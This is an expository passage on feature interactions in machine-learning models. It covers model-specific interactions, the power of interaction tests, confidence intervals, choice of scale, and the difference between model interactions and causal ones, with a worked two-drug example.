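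Even a large interaction may be specific to one trained model. Suppose the target is x1 + x2, one model has learned x1 + x2 + 0.2x1x2 and another has learned x1 + x2 − 0.2x1x2. Both have an expected squared error of 0.04 on top of the noise, so comparing their accuracy cannot distinguish them. But their double differences are 0.8 and −0.8, so an analyst would say that the features reinforce each other in the first model and weaken each other in the second. Models can differ even more when the features are nearly identical, because several interactions then fit the data almost equally well.

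Models trained the same way except for the random seed can also differ internally. He et al. compared five such language models, all with GPT-2's architecture, on choosing between two names. All were at least 98.9 percent accurate, but with a success threshold of 95 percent, some needed two attention heads to carry the answer and others needed three.

An analyst can check how stable an interaction is by retraining the model several times and comparing the double differences. Changing only the random seed shows the variation due to randomness in training, but every model is still fitted to the same sample, including its chance patterns. Resampling the training cases as well gives a better idea of how much the interaction would vary.

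In simulations, where the true function is known, an analyst can also separate the explanation method's errors from the model's. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* applies each method first to the true function and then to a model trained on 3,000 simulated rows. Any error on the true function must come from the method. Further error on the trained model may reflect interactions that training created.

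### When a test does not reject

A non-significant result does not show that the features act separately, because the test may have had too few cases to detect an interaction. In the regression example with 100 cases, the product coefficient has a standard error of 0.1, so a test at the 5 percent level would miss a true coefficient of 0.2 about half the time. With 400 cases, the test would miss that coefficient about 2 percent of the time.

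A confidence interval is more informative than a non-significant p-value. With 100 cases, an estimate of 0.05 gives a 95 percent interval from about −0.15 to 0.25, so the interaction could still be sizeable. To claim that any interaction is negligible, the analyst must first decide what size would matter and then show that every value in the interval is smaller than that in magnitude. If that size is 0.1, this takes at least 385 cases even when the estimate is zero.

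The test may also have used the wrong inputs. If a lender's model penalises low income only in applicants under 30, a test on older applicants will find no interaction, however large the sample. Or it may have used the wrong scale. Predicted probabilities of 0.1 with neither factor, 0.3 with either one alone and 0.5 with both are additive, but their log-odds have a double difference of about −0.5.

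When the test is for an interaction in the target, the model may have been unable to learn that interaction, as with boosted trees that split only once. Some interactions that a test misses are too small to affect any decision, so missing them does no harm.

### Interactions in the model and in the world

An interaction in f shows how the prediction changes when the inputs change, which may differ from how the outcome would change if someone changed the same quantities in the world. A crop model might multiply fertiliser use by local umbrella sales, because umbrella sales rise in wet years, when fertiliser works better. Selling more umbrellas would then change the predicted benefit of fertiliser but not the harvest.

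The difference remains even if f equals the target function, because the target describes average outcomes among the cases as they occur. Suppose two drugs each lower blood pressure by 10 points, whether or not the patient takes the other. Doctors prescribe both only to patients whose untreated pressure would be 165, and the untreated pressure of all other patients is 150. The average readings are:

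| | No drug B | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| No drug A | 150 | 140 |
| Drug A | 140 | 145 |

The double difference is 145 − 140 − 140 + 150 = 15. A perfectly accurate model would contain this interaction, and a test with enough data would confirm it. The drugs' effects add up, but a reader might conclude from the interaction that the drugs interfere with each other. Including untreated pressure as a feature would help only if the data contained patients with similar untreated pressure in all four groups.

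Assigning the drugs at random would remove the false interaction, because the four groups would then have the same untreated pressure on average. Experimenters can randomise only the features they control. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of Interaction*, distinguish types of interaction mainly by the nature of the factors involved. For example, if a trial randomises only the drug, an interaction between the drug and a patient's age can show that the drug works better in older patients, but not that age itself is the reason.
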